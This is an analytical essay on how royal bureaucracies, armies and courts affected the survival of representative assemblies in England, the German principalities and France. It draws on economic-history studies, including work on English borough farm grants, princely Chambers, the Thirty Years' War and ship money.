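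This reply is a large concession to Boucoyannis, because the western European kingdom with the most effective early tax system also ended up with the most durable parliament. Stasavage adds that the English crown's strength depended on local meetings from the start. The Normans never repeated the Domesday survey, which suggests even they lacked the staff to keep its information up to date.

### Parliaments under child kings

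Kings who inherited as children help show how a ruler's strength affected parliament, because the early death of the previous king was often a matter of chance. Boucoyannis reports that Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell found that parliaments met more often while the ruler was under age. This looks like evidence that assemblies gained from royal weakness.

Boucoyannis objects that frequent meetings don't prove a parliament is strong, since a parliament may keep meeting because it can't agree on anything. This is fair, and Poland shows how it could happen. But the objection also weakens her own argument, which relies on how regularly the English parliament met.

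Her other answer is more convincing. Henry III became king in 1216 at nine, and his minority had lasting effects because his grandfather Henry II had already built a system of royal courts, which Henry III's son Edward I later strengthened. She says the same of minorities in the Crown of Aragon, where kings had already built up judicial authority. Elsewhere in Europe, assemblies that flourished under weak rulers often had little lasting effect.

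Both findings could be true. Powerful kings may have created institutions that reached the whole country, and their subjects may have gained influence over those institutions when the next king was a child or had lost a war. Subjects would then have needed both strong kings and periods of royal weakness to gain that influence.

### Towns that collected their own taxes

The best statistical evidence from England supports the other side. In *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments*, Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer (2022) studied all 554 boroughs (towns with a market and a trading community) that existed in England by 1348.

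In towns that belonged to the king, the sheriff collected the ordinary royal dues. He often won his post at auction by offering the king a fixed yearly sum, called a farm, and kept anything he raised above it. Sheriffs usually served for only a few years and knew little about trade, so they had good reason to take as much as they could from merchants while in office.

From 1130, kings sold some towns a "Farm Grant", the right to collect these dues and choose local officials themselves. Andover had been worth £80 a year to the king. Under its charter of 1205, it agreed to pay another £15 to run its own affairs and £10 more to keep that right permanently. Bristol's merchants asked for a similar arrangement in 1283, arguing that nobody understood trade as well as merchants did.

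In the 2020 revision of their working paper, Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer (2017) count 90 boroughs that had received a Farm Grant by 1348. Of these, 64 (71 per cent) had their own seats in parliament, compared with 66 of the 464 boroughs without one (14 per cent). After allowing for whether the king owned the town, a borough with a Farm Grant was 46.6 percentage points more likely to have seats. Of the 64 boroughs with both, 58 received the grant before they gained seats.

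Angelucci and colleagues tested whether rich trading towns won both privileges simply because they were rich. They looked at boroughs on the coast, navigable rivers or Roman roads, where trade was easier. Such places were more likely to have seats if they belonged to the king, but this advantage made almost no difference among boroughs that belonged to other lords, who rarely gave Farm Grants. The main result also held when they compared only the poorer half of the king's boroughs with the richer half of the others. They acknowledge that kings didn't hand out grants at random, so some unmeasured difference between towns could still explain the result.

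Seats in parliament were most common among towns where royal officials had least access. By 1348, seats were held by 87 per cent of the towns with a Farm Grant that had also won the right to keep the sheriff out or to deal directly with the Exchequer, compared with 59 per cent of other towns with Farm Grants. This fits the idea that the king called towns to parliament when his agents could not easily tax them.

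The towns' independence also seems to have helped parliament survive. Centuries later, boroughs with medieval Farm Grants were better at resisting royal attempts to control their councils and tended to let more of their inhabitants vote. They were also more likely to raise volunteers to fight for parliament when civil war broke out in 1642.

Even so, about half of the boroughs with seats had never had a Farm Grant, so the grants can't fully explain which towns were represented. The king also created much of the towns' independence. *The Medieval Roots of Inclusive Institutions*, an earlier version of the study, identifies John and Henry III as the kings who made the most grants, often during wars with France. They gave up future control in return for money. Angelucci and colleagues think a strong monarchy was one reason the outcome favored parliament, because the English crown could tax towns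 that belonged to other lords and bring them into the same assembly.

### A strong crown with few paid officials

English kings were strong mainly because they could make other people work for them, rather than because they had many officials. In *Explaining Functional Layering and Institutional Fusion* (2021), another chapter of her book, Boucoyannis shows that the crown conscripted its subjects on a large scale to do judicial work that paid officials did in France. The landowners who collected taxes in the counties were conscripted in much the same way.

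This allows both sides to be partly right. England had a strong crown, as Boucoyannis says, but it also lacked a bureaucracy.

The king could compel individual landowners to work for him, but he also needed their consent as a group. In 1303 he could seize the estates of three tax collectors in Essex who were late because other landowners were still willing to work for him. If landowners in every county had delayed together, he would have had nobody to send to seize their estates. King John came close to this position in 1215. An agreement in parliament made it harder for landowners to obstruct a tax afterwards.

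On this view, an assembly stayed effective where the ruler depended on local elites and could also make them attend and keep their agreements. Poland's king depended on his nobles but couldn't make them abide by majority decisions. Castile's king depended on the towns but had little hold over the nobles, so his assembly was too narrow to defend itself. Holland fits better than it first appears to. Boucoyannis argues that its medieval counts had stopped nobles from dominating the countryside and set up courts that could enforce debts. Lenders could therefore trust the towns long before the province governed itself.

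In 1302, Philip IV's France was hardly more bureaucratic than England. Philip differed from Edward I mainly in that he could demand little unpaid work from his subjects. Later French kings may have hired officials, and sold offices to them, partly because they could not make their subjects work unpaid as English kings did. If so, the officials were a sign of royal weakness, and that weakness may have contributed more to the fall of the Estates General than the officials did.

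The combined explanation fits these countries well, but it is easy to fit two conditions to five cases. It would be more convincing if it also worked for countries that were not used to develop it. Compulsion is also difficult to distinguish from consent in the records, because a landowner would have sent the same money to the Exchequer whether he collected a tax out of fear of the king or because parliament had granted it.

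### The excise after 1688

England eventually acquired a large bureaucracy. In the 1530s Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell set up separate departments for different kinds of revenue. Parliament did not design or supervise them, but it remained strong enough to restrict a 1539 bill that would have let the king rule by decree. It passed the weakened bill and repealed it in 1547. The new departments managed money at the centre, but local landowners still assessed parliamentary taxes in the counties.

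The excise was different because its own officers assessed it. It was a tax on goods made or sold inside the country, above all beer, and parliament introduced it in 1643 to pay for its war against Charles I. After the monarchy returned in 1660, private contractors collected most of the excise until 1683, when the crown took over with salaried officers. These officers visited breweries, measured the vats and recorded the results, and supervisors checked their figures. They also moved between districts so that they would not grow too friendly with the brewers. By the historian John Brewer's count, the service had about 1,200 employees in 1690 and nearly 5,000 by the early 1780s.

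In its first years as a professional service, the tax administration seems to have been a threat to parliament. In 1685 parliament granted James II the customs and excise for life. He sent its members home that November and never let them meet again. The revenue might have let him rule without parliament for a long time, but in 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange invaded and took the throne. Stasavage stresses that the invasion could easily have failed. If it had, England might now be a standard example of a country where the king replaced parliament with tax officials.

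After 1688 parliament met every year and took charge of taxation and public borrowing. It passed an average of 121 acts a year over the next century, up from 13 a year over the previous two centuries. The Treasury ran the excise, but parliament set the duties and could examine the accounts. Lenders trusted the government more because parliament backed its debts and the excise officers collected the money to pay them. Officials and the assembly now made each other more effective, as the sequencing argument would predict for a country where the assembly came first.

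Members of parliament were less keen on officials who might inspect their own property. They kept the land tax, which fell on people like themselves, under unpaid local commissioners whom parliament named. In 1733 the prime minister, Robert Walpole, tried to extend the excise to wine and tobacco. His opponents warned that officers would pry into shops and homes, and he had to drop the plan.

Officials could also weaken parliament from inside, as they had the Byzantine senate. Walpole gave more members of the Commons paid government posts and expected their votes in return. Governments also used the revenue services in elections, since thousands of officers had votes and could lose their jobs. In 1782 parliament responded by taking the vote away from customs and excise officers.

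## German princes, their treasuries and the end of their parliaments

England is a single case, and unusual in many ways. The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe until 1806, allows a closer comparison because it contained hundreds of states under one emperor and one system of law. Many of these states had their own estates. Some of these assemblies disappeared in the seventeenth century, while others lasted until Napoleon's armies arrived. The German principalities varied a great deal, although Ertman grouped them together as states whose rulers didn't share power.

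### What a Chamber did

A German prince had to get his estates' agreement to each new tax separately and explain what it was for, as Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand describe in *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity* (2024). Many estates also administered the taxes, paid troops and appointed officials, according to Bosshart and Weigand's *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy* (2025).

Princes did not need parliament's consent to collect revenue from their demesnes, but around 1500 few of them knew how much of this revenue they had. Local offices collected the money and spent most of it on the spot, and a single official gathered what was left. A prince who ran short often pawned a town or district to a nobleman, who lent him money and took over the revenue. In Albertine Saxony, one of the two Saxon states, about half of the prince's demesne was in pawn.

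In the sixteenth century some princes set up a Chamber (*Hofkammer* or *Rentkammer*) to deal with this. It was a permanent office of trained officials who combined the accounts of all the local offices, inspected those offices, and kept a record of what the prince owned. A Chamber didn't need many people. Württemberg's had a master, six councillors, a secretary, a bookkeeper and four scribes. In Hesse, the Chamber's rules introduced lists of the villages in the demesne, and by 1585 the landgrave had a table showing what each local office brought in.

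Chambers are an imperfect test of the claim about bureaucracy. They gave the prince no new taxes, and at first they didn't handle the money that the estates granted. They reduced an information asymmetry, but mostly between the prince and his own local officials. If a Chamber weakened the estates, it probably did so by giving the prince more money of his own.

### Using war taxes to identify cause

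Cantoni and colleagues followed 636 territories from 1400 to 1789 and found Chambers in 39 of them. Württemberg, then under Habsburg administration, set up the first in 1521, and the tiny county of Reuß-Greiz set up the last in 1770. Comparing territories with and without Chambers could be misleading, because a capable prince might set up a Chamber and also win wars for reasons unrelated to it.

They therefore used the emperor's war taxes, which pushed princes towards a Chamber but didn't depend on how capable the princes were. From 1530 the princes had to collect these taxes from their own subjects, and a prince whose officials handled the money efficiently could keep what he saved. A register of 1521 fixed each territory's share, but the total changed unpredictably with the emperor's wars. The imperial diet, where the princes met the emperor, approved six million guilders in 1566–67, 1.5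 million in 1570 and 7.5 million in 1576.

In their *Supplement to “The Rise of Fiscal Capacity”* (2024), they express the prince's decision as a rule. He sets up a Chamber if

(*D* + *T* + *I*) × *ρ* × *μ* > *P*

Here *D* is his demesne income, *T* is a sudden expense, *I* is the imperial tax he must collect and *P* is what the Chamber costs. Poor administration wastes a share *ρ* of the money, and a Chamber prevents a share *μ* of that waste. Suppose a prince has a demesne income of 50,000 guilders and an unexpected bill of 10,000. If a tenth of the money is wasted and a Chamber would halve the waste, the Chamber would save him 3,000 guilders, so he won't pay 3,500 for one. If the emperor then demands 20,000, the saving rises to 4,000 and the Chamber is worth having.

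Princes behaved roughly like this. Territories were more likely to set up a Chamber in decades when they owed more imperial tax, and the estimate is more than three times its standard error. Cantoni and colleagues also used the tax demands to predict which territories would have Chambers. The predicted Chambers had effects in the same direction as the real ones, but larger.

This method works only if the imperial taxes affected a territory's fortunes through its Chamber and in no other way. They argue that this holds, but there is some room for doubt because the imperial diet of 1530 also gave princes the right to tax all their subjects for this purpose, which may have strengthened them whether or not they had a Chamber.

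### Survival, size and revenue

The clearest effect was on survival. An average territory had a 0.13 per cent chance each year of disappearing through war or conquest, and a Chamber reduced the risk by about 0.14 percentage points, enough to cancel it. A Chamber also made a prince about 84 per cent less likely to sell his territory off altogether. It did not change the chance that the ruling family would die out. This is reassuring, because bookkeeping could not affect whether a prince had heirs, and an apparent effect there would have suggested a flaw in the comparison.

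A century after setting up a Chamber, a territory was the sole ruler of about 27 per cent more towns than before. It was also better at keeping them. An attack on a town normally raised its chance of changing rulers that year by 1.2 percentage points, but by only 0.1 points in territories with Chambers. These territories also built more fortifications, and their princes' daughters married into better-connected families. The Chamber in Albertine Saxony paid a dowry of 20,952 guilders for one such marriage.

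Some of the results disappear when the calculation includes a separate long-term trend of growth or decline for each territory. The effects of Chambers built up slowly, so they are hard to distinguish from such a trend.

The evidence on revenue is much thinner. Historians depend on records that the Chambers themselves created, so figures from both before and after the reform exist for only two territories. In Hesse, which set up its Chamber in 1546, yearly revenue rose by more than 36,000 guilders between 1540 and 1550, though it had already been growing. In Albertine Saxony the average yield of a tax on drink rose from about 21,000 to 26,000 guilders a year. Pawned land provides some indirect evidence. In 1561 a Hessian Chamber clerk complained that he couldn't cover the prince's spending because most of the local offices were in pawn. By 1569 the Chamber had bought back 28 of them.

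### Chambers and the estates

Cantoni and colleagues conclude that Chambers shifted power from the estates to the princes. They base this on historians' accounts and didn't estimate the effect. In Ansbach, for example, a committee of the estates had audited the finances. After the Chamber was established, the government dissolved the committee and gave its work to the Chamber, on the grounds that the Chamber was better at it. Similar changes happened in Bavaria, Hesse, Würzburg and Albertine Saxony.

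They collected the dates when estates were active only to check that assemblies didn't explain the growth of territories with Chambers. In the supplement they report no correlation between those dates and the arrival of a Chamber. A few examples show how much the order of the two and the gap between them varied.

| Territory | Chamber set up | Estates active |
|---|---|---|
| Württemberg | 1521 | 1457–1805 |
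| Albertine Saxony | 1524 | 1485–1831 |
| Mainz | 1532 | 1346–1526 |
| Hesse | 1546 | 1532–1628 |
| Bavaria | 1550 | 1302–1803 |
| Electoral Palatinate | 1557 | 1603–1623 |
| Brandenburg | 1577 | 1345–1653 |
| Mecklenburg-Schwerin | 1660 | 1279–1918 |

Of the 39 territories with Chambers, 36 had estates at some point, and 21 of those still had them in 1789. Two of the other fifteen had lost their estates before the Chamber was established. In the remaining thirteen, the typical gap between the Chamber's establishment and the end of the estates was more than fifty years, so if Chambers did destroy the estates, they usually did so very slowly.

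These dates also allow a rough test of Stasavage's sequencing argument. In 26 territories the estates were already active when the Chamber was set up, but eleven of those territories lost their estates before 1789, so predating the Chamber evidently did not guarantee survival.

The dates need care, because estates could exist in law without much power. Bavaria's full diet last met in 1669, and a committee then acted for it. Cleves-Mark's estates appear to end in 1614, when the duchy passed to Brandenburg, but they were still opposing their new ruler decades later. Some estates may have had to accept worse terms after a Chamber was set up, as the theory predicts, but nobody has measured this.

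The Thirty Years' War is another possible cause. Nine of the fifteen early losses came between 1618 and 1668, during the war or in the twenty years after it.

### Soldiers in the town

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 as a revolt in Bohemia, turned into a conflict between Catholics and Protestants, and drew in Denmark, Sweden and France. At its height some 300,000 men were under arms, and they lived almost entirely off the places they passed through.

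Bosshart and Weigand studied 2,230 towns in 478 states for every year from 1500 to 1789. They recorded that soldiers came to 863 of the towns during the war, and compared how those towns and the others changed after 1618.

Towns that had seen soldiers became 10.7 percentage points more likely to have lost their regional parliament, an increase of 67 per cent relative to the average of 16 per cent for all towns and years. Direct taxation by the ruler without the estates' approval became 6.1 points more common, an increase of 88 per cent relative to the average of 7 per cent. Before the war, the towns that later saw soldiers and those that did not had been changing in much the same way.

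The 2,230 towns belonged to only 128 parliamentary regions, and a typical region had seven towns, so the towns are not separate tests. The result for parliaments also appears when regions are compared instead of towns. The evidence on taxes comes from surviving town account books that mention a ruler's tax by name, and it covers only 1,458 towns. It can show that the tax existed, but not how heavy it was.

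### Routes the armies could have taken

Armies preferred fortified towns and towns on trade routes, which might have lost their parliaments anyway. Towns in territories with a Chamber were also more likely to see soldiers, so the apparent effect of the war could partly be an effect of the Chamber. Bosshart and Weigand checked for this by allowing towns with these features to follow a different path after 1618. The effect on parliaments fell only from 10.7 points to 10.2.

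They also used the generals' own plans. After the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus won the battle of Breitenfeld in September 1631, his war council debated whether to march on Vienna or turn towards the Catholic bishoprics in the south and west, and narrowly chose the bishoprics. A town on the road south therefore saw Swedish soldiers partly because of a decision that had nothing to do with its parliament.

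Bosshart and Weigand used commanders' letters and biographies, including the correspondence of the Swedish chancellor Axel Oxenstierna, to reconstruct 307 movements that armies considered but didn't make, alongside 548 that they did. They calculated the fastest route between the fortified towns on each campaign and measured how far every other town was from it. They then combined the real and rejected choices into 1,000 alternative versions of the war and calculated each town's average distance from the armies across them. The difference between a town's actual distance and this average measures how lucky or unlucky it was.

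Frankfurt on the Oder, for instance, was on the armies' route in every version, so its exposure can't be attributed to luck. Schweinfurt was on the real route but not on all the alternatives, and on average it would have been farther from the armies' path.

With this method, soldiers raised the chance that a town lost its parliament by 64 percentage points. Bosshart and Weigand suggest that the estimate is so much larger because the method concentrates on the main armies and on remote towns, where a big army made the most difference. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 17 points to more than 100, which is impossible. It is therefore better evidence that soldiers harmed parliaments than of how much they harmed them.

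### Feeding an ally's army

Passing armies do not seem to have weakened assemblies simply by ruining their members. The results are similar after excluding towns that soldiers destroyed, towns near major battles, or towns that changed hands after the war. The effects were also larger where the soldiers were on the same side as the town's ruler, although those soldiers were less likely to destroy anything.

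| Change after soldiers came, in percentage points | Soldiers allied with the ruler | Other soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament eliminated | 12.8 | 7.6 |
| Direct taxes by the ruler | 8.2 | 2.9 |

Bosshart and Weigand attribute this to how armies obtained supplies. When the Catholic general Tilly occupied Coesfeld in 1623, each captain was entitled to twenty pounds of bread, twelve pounds of meat and two hens, among other things. Soldiers could take these by force, but plunder ruined discipline and left nothing for the next month. Commanders therefore preferred a regular levy, which an allied prince could organise through his own officials.

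Towns often had reasons to go along with this. In 1631 people complained that soldiers didn't respect town officials, who couldn't make them pay for their provisions. A prince's official had more authority with the army and could bring in supplies from the surrounding countryside. In 1646 the war commissariat, the office that supplied the troops, sent a commissioner to Neumarkt in the Upper Palatinate to do this. By 1649, after the war, a local official of the prince was assessing what the town owed.

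A simplified version of their formal model shows why a town that expected a long war might accept such an official even if it expected him to stay. Suppose that supplying the army through the estates costs the town 10 a year while the war lasts. Supplying it through the prince costs 8 a year, but he will go on collecting in peacetime, so over two years he costs 16. If the war is sure to end after the first year, the estates cost only 10 and the town should stay with them. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a second year of war, the estates cost 18 on average, so the prince is cheaper even though his tax is permanent.

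This depends on the estates having been slower and more expensive than the prince. The examples make that plausible, but Bosshart and Weigand did not measure it. Soldiers who were not the ruler's allies also made parliaments more likely to disappear, so cooperation between princes and friendly generals can't be the whole explanation.

Their view of the mechanism has changed. *Shifting Elites* (2023), an earlier draft, emphasised that the war had weakened the landed nobility and so reduced its bargaining power. Both accounts fit the fact that parliaments lost power where armies had been, but the difference matters for the argument about officials, because a prince facing nobles who had become too poor to resist might have won without any new officials.

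### Towns that took their rulers to court

Unlike England, France and Castile, the Empire had a court above the ruler, the Imperial High Court (*Reichskammergericht*). Subjects who thought their prince was breaking the law could sue him there. The court ordered several minor rulers, including the counts of Isenburg and Oettingen, not to levy taxes arbitrarily. It had no direct means of enforcing its decisions and relied on its prestige, which made even powerful princes reluctant to defy it.

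Bosshart and Weigand compared towns that had sued their ruler between 1600 and 1618 with towns that had not. The arrival of soldiers made towns 12.5 percentage points more likely to lose their parliament if they had not sued, but only about 3 points more likely if they had.

The towns that went to court may have been better organised and might have successfully defended their parliaments anyway. To test this, the researchers used the deaths of judges. Judges had to come from the litigants' own region or a neighbouring one, and replacing one who died took a long time, so a town could lose access to the court by bad luck. Towns whose luck made a lawsuit more likely were also protected from about 8 of the 12 points of the war's effect.

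This is fairly good evidence that law could protect an assembly from a ruler who already had soldiers and tax collectors. It also helps explain how subjects can hold a ruler to his promises, which is a problem in bargaining theory. English subjects had to enforce those promises themselves in parliament, but some Germans could ask an outside judge to do it.

### Brandenburg and Württemberg

Brandenburg had a Chamber of professional officials managing the elector's demesne from 1577, 76 years before its last full diet. The elector still needed the estates' money, and his descendant Frederick the Great later described the estates as having been "masters of the government" before the Thirty Years' War.

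In 1653 the diet granted the elector Frederick William 530,000 talers over six years to pay for soldiers, and in return he confirmed the nobles' privileges, including their power over their peasants. When another war broke out in 1655, he demanded far more than the diet had granted, used troops to collect it, and never called a full diet again.

The officials who took over direct taxation came from the army instead of the Chamber. War commissioners had travelled with the troops to organise their pay and supplies. Under Frederick William they became a permanent general war commissariat, which supervised taxes as well as the army. Hintze thought these commissariats were the core of the later Prussian administration, and the historian Perry Anderson called the whole bureaucracy "an offshoot of the Army".

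In Cleves-Mark, the western duchy that had passed to Brandenburg, the elector used force against the estates. He also won over part of the nobility with posts and favours, until rival groups of nobles met separately. In 1667 he wrote that he owed his position first to God and then to his army.

Even after the ruler had stopped asking the assembly for consent, he still needed local elites to run his taxes, as in Castile. In the Brandenburg countryside, the commissioner who supervised a district's taxes was usually a local nobleman whom his neighbours had nominated.

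Württemberg had the earliest Chamber in the study, and its estates lasted another 284 years. They had taken over the duke's debts in 1514 in exchange for the right to approve taxes. They also had their own standing committees and treasury, and a better-organised demesne did not give the duke control of the money in that treasury.

In the mid-eighteenth century, Duke Carl Eugen tried to tax without consent to pay for his army. In 1764 the estates sued him in the Aulic Council, the emperor's other high court. Three Protestant kings, including Frederick the Great of Prussia, supported their case. In 1770 the duke had to accept a settlement that confirmed the estates' rights. Brandenburg's estates could not easily have done the same, because electors held privileges that blocked most of their subjects' appeals to the imperial courts.

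Württemberg is also hard to reconcile with Boucoyannis's view that lasting parliaments needed strong rulers who could make their nobles attend. Its nobles had left the diet in the sixteenth century and answered directly to the emperor. The remaining towns and clergy defended the diet for more than two hundred years, although a similarly narrow assembly in Castile had collapsed.

### Officials, soldiers or emergency

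The German evidence gives little support to the idea that any professional bureaucracy would undermine an assembly, since most estates coexisted with professional Chambers for generations. It better supports a narrower claim, that assemblies were in danger once a ruler's officials could assess and collect the taxes that had previously needed consent. In Brandenburg, the commissariat could do this, unlike the Chamber.

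The order of events after 1618 is consistent with the narrower claim. Direct taxes by rulers became more common almost immediately in towns where soldiers had been present, while those towns' parliaments disappeared gradually over the following decades. The wartime emergency alone can't explain the loss of the parliaments, since it was over by 1648 and many of them disappeared later. More probably, the war gave princes a way of collecting taxes that they could keep using afterwards.

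But princes also kept soldiers. The towns where direct taxes spread were also producing more military officers, and a growing share of their nobles served in the army. Since the war increased both taxes and the number of soldiers, Bosshart and Weigand can't say whether a prince with tax officials but no army could have dismissed his estates, though the elector of Brandenburg apparently thought he couldn't have.

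Most estates that survived the seventeenth century outlasted their princes' attempts to get rid of them. Of the 21 that still existed in 1789, fourteen ended between 1801 and 1810, when Napoleon's wars broke up the Empire and abolished or absorbed many of its states. Württemberg's ruler dissolved his estates in December 1805, within days of the treaty that freed him from the emperor's authority.

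## Rulers who tried to tax without their assemblies

If the theory is right, a ruler who taxed without consent and without his own officials should have collected little or met resistance he could not overcome. An outside court settled the matter in Württemberg, but no such court stood above the rulers of France, England, Hungary or Lower Austria, so their attempts show more directly how far a ruler could get.

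### France: tax officials who bought their posts

The Estates General of 1355 created officials called *élus* ("chosen men") to control the collection of the tax it had granted. The crown soon took them over. By the 1620s, élus had bought their posts. They divided the king's direct tax, the *taille*, among the parishes of a district, and villagers collected it from their neighbours. Most of France paid this way, but a few large provinces still had estates, which agreed a total with the king's representatives and collected it through their own agents.

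Between 1628 and 1632 the government of Louis XIII and his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, tried to introduce élus, royal officials who assessed taxes, into Dauphiné, Burgundy, Provence and Languedoc, but not Brittany. In Burgundy, according to HiSCoD, a database of historical conflicts, the plan implied the end of the estates, royal control of tax collection and new offices for sale. The king would profit from selling the offices before the new officials had assessed anybody. Because the élus would own their posts, they would not have been a true bureaucracy, but they would have taken over the estates' main job.

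| Province | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dauphiné | Nobles and commoners were already fighting over who should pay the taille | The élus stayed, and the estates did not meet again until 1788 |
| Burgundy | Riot in Dijon, February 1630 | The king withdrew the élus in 1631 for about 1.6 million livres |
| Provence | Riots in Aix, autumn 1630 | The king withdrew the élus in 1631 for about 1.5 million livres, but the full estates stopped meeting after 1639 |
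| Languedoc | Members of the estates joined a revolt in 1632 | The king defeated the revolt, then withdrew the élus on strict conditions, and the estates met until 1789 |

The Dijon rioters were winegrowers and artisans. Holt (1997) interprets the riot as political opposition to new wine taxes and to the élus, and finds that the rioters shared much of their political culture with the city's elite. In Languedoc the resistance came from the governor, the duke of Montmorency. *Pouvoir monarchique et pouvoir provincial* (1982) lists him among the commissioners who brought the king's orders to the estates. In 1632 he joined a rebellion led by the king's brother, and Richelieu had him executed that October.

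Resistance alone can't explain the outcomes, since Languedoc got rid of the élus even though its rebels lost. Money and timing also mattered. Michel de Marillac, the minister most committed to the plan, fell from power in November 1630, and Richelieu was willing to sell the provinces their exemption. A province could buy it only if its three orders agreed to raise the money. In Dauphiné the orders were suing each other over the taille and did not unite to defend the estates.

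Burgundy and Provence each paid about a million and a half livres to avoid the king's officials. These payments also show how officials could improve a king's bargaining position without doing any work.

Estates that collected their own taxes lasted longer than those that did not. Normandy had long had royal élus alongside its estates, which stopped meeting in the 1650s. Swann's *Provincial Power and Absolute Monarchy* lists Normandy, Dauphiné, Guyenne and the Auvergne among the provinces whose estates lapsed. This pattern fits the claim about officials, but cause could also have run the other way, because only well-organised estates could keep the élus out. Provence fits less well, because a smaller assembly of its communities replaced the full estates even though the province had no élus after 1631.

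The estates that survived did not keep taxes down very well. Swann (1999), in *War and Finance in Burgundy in the Reign of Louis XIV, 1661-1715*, reports that Languedoc's taxes rose from about 1.2 million livres in 1628 to more than 5 million in 1643, a level they did not reach again until 1691. According to William Beik, whose explanation Swann summarises, the province's elite put up with royal taxation because much of the money stayed in Languedoc, where it fed troops, built the Canal du Midi and paid the salaries and pensions of local notables. The peasants who paid most of the tax gained little from this arrangement.

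Burgundy's estates met every three years and could still bargain over how much they paid the king. (Their standing committee, which ran tax collection, was also called the chamber of élus, but it mostly represented the estates.) In January 1668 the governor had orders to ask for 1.5 million livres and settle for 1.2 million. The third estate, which spoke for the towns, proposed 500,000. After eight days of bidding, the three orders had reached 1,050,000, plus a small customary grant. Louis XIV then told them to pay 1.2 million or cover the cost of supplying the troops who marched through the province, and they paid the 1.2 million.

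Three years later the king asked for a million, and the estates refused to go above 950,000. He accepted this and then took off another 150,000. So the bargaining had some effect, but refusing outright was risky. When the estates did so in 1658, the king exiled them.

Provinces with estates could still pay less tax than the rest. Figures that the finance minister Jacques Necker published in 1784 put taxes per head in Brittany at about half the national average, though Brittany's exemption from the salt tax accounts for part of the difference. Languedoc paid close to the average. In the eighteenth century some reformers saw the estates of Languedoc, which the crown had nearly abolished in 1632, as an example of good administration and wanted more assemblies like them. Michel's *Les États de Languedoc, éditeurs des Lumières ?* quotes the marquis de Mirabeau, who offered them as a model for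 new assemblies in other provinces.

### England: ship money

Charles I dissolved parliament in 1629 and did not call another for eleven years. In October 1634 he ordered ports and coastal counties to provide ships for the navy, or money instead. In August 1635 he extended the demand to all of England and Wales, and repeated it every year until 1639. Earlier kings had required ships from the coast in emergencies, but a regular peacetime tax on inland counties was new, and no parliament had granted it.

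Charles had no tax service to collect the money. His Privy Council fixed a sum for each county, so it did not need to find out what anyone owned. *Ship Money during the Personal Rule of Charles I* (Gill, 1990) describes how the work then passed down to the villages. The sheriff, a landowner who served for a year without pay, divided the county's sum among its districts. Constables and parish assessors divided it again among their neighbours and seized the goods of anyone who would not pay. In two Bedfordshire villages in 1638, these goods included a Bible, a candlestick, a warming pan and a grey horse.

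*Patterns of Ship Money Payments*, a later part of Gill's thesis, tracks the payments using the navy treasurer's weekly accounts. The figures below exclude London, which supplied its own ships, except for £810 in the last row. Each figure covers about eighteen months from the order, or "writ", except that the 1634 figure ends in December 1635 and the 1639 figure in December 1640.

| Writ | Money received | Paid by the end of the sheriff's year | Eventually paid |
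|---|---|---|---|
| 1634 (coast only) | £79,000 | Not given | 95% |
| 1635 | £190,000 | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| 1636 | £188,000 | 87.8% | 96.5% |
| 1637 | £172,000 | 72.4% | 91.4% |
| 1638 (about a third of the usual charge) | £56,000 | 61.9% | 80.9% |
| 1639 | £42,000 | 20.3% | 20.9% |

Ship money did extremely well for its first few years. The writ of 1635 brought in about three and a half times as much as one of the five subsidies that parliament granted in 1628, which raised £275,000 in total, or £55,000 each. It also reached more people. In Titchfield in Hampshire, 71 people had paid a subsidy in the 1620s, but more than 200 paid ship money in 1637. A king with hardly any tax officials could evidently collect a great deal without consent, at least for a while, which is a serious problem for the simple version of the claim.

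Historians disagree about how willingly people paid ship money. Many relied on Gordon's *The Collection of Ship-Money in the Reign of Charles I* (1910), which used accounts that officials drew up years after the writs. Gill objects that these accounts don't show how late payments were. Monmouthshire paid its whole charge for 1635 by Christmas, while Suffolk took until February 1637, but both appear in Gordon's figures as having paid in full. The weekly accounts show payment slowing every year, even while totals were still high.

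Much of the early resistance was indirect. People who objected to the tax itself could complain that their assessment was unfair, and hundreds of such disputes reached the Privy Council each year. Many complaints were genuine, because the sheriffs had no up-to-date valuations and the gentry were used to paying less than their share. Constables also disliked enforcing the tax against people they knew. One in Lincolnshire said he would rather answer to the Privy Council than seize his neighbours' goods.

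The Council handled this fairly skilfully at first. In Essex it overcame the earl of Warwick's obstruction, and the share the county paid by the end of the sheriff's year rose from 68.7 per cent in 1635 to 95 per cent in 1636.

The legal argument became public when John Hampden, a Buckinghamshire landowner, refused to pay ship money. While the judges considered his case in 1637 and 1638, many counties delayed payment. By the end of June 1638 the treasurer had received £109,000, nearly £30,000 less than at the same point a year earlier. Shropshire had paid only a third of its charge, but it paid most of the rest over the next six months, after the judges had narrowly found for the king. Gill thinks the county had been holding its money until it knew the result. The ruling also frightened people, since it implied that not even an act of parliament could take away the king's right to raise money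 for defence.

The usual explanation for the final collapse of ship money is the war with Scotland, which began in 1639. Counties had to pay for soldiers as well as ships, and bad harvests had left some of them poor. Gill doubts that the war was decisive, because every county that owed money under the 1638 writ had paid something by November 1639. But this evidence is not conclusive, since the 1638 writ was for only about a third of the usual sum, and the next one was for the full amount.

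The 1639 writ raised less cash than the much smaller demand before it. Ten counties paid nothing, including Rutland, which had paid in full in each of the previous four years. If people had simply run out of money, we would expect them to have paid roughly what they had managed the year before.

People now expected a parliament. In December 1639, just after issuing the new writ, Charles had decided to call one. In March the sheriff of Berkshire reported that his county was slow to pay mainly because people hoped parliament would get the tax cancelled. Some sheriffs probably had similar hopes. Simonds D'Ewes, who became sheriff of Suffolk that winter, privately thought ship money unlawful. *Sir Simonds D'Ewes and the levying of ship money, 1635–1640* concludes that as sheriff he avoided both neglect and zeal while finding ways to oppose the levy. The share Suffolk had paid by the end of the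 sheriff's year fell from 74.2 to 9.7 per cent.

Parliament met in April 1640, and Charles dissolved it after three weeks. Nearly two-thirds of the money from the last writ arrived after the dissolution, which suggests that some people had been waiting to see what parliament would do. The writ still raised only a fifth of what he had asked for. The unpaid service that Boucoyannis regards as a source of royal strength had become a weakness, because Charles had nobody else to send when many of the sheriffs and constables stopped trying to collect the money.

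A second parliament met in November 1640 and declared ship money illegal the next year. Charles needed an army to fight the Scots, and ship money paid only for the navy, so the tax was not the only reason parliament returned. In 1637 a newsletter writer, John Burghe, had predicted that the tax would "become perpetual". Without the Scottish war he might have been right, although payments were already slowing when he wrote.

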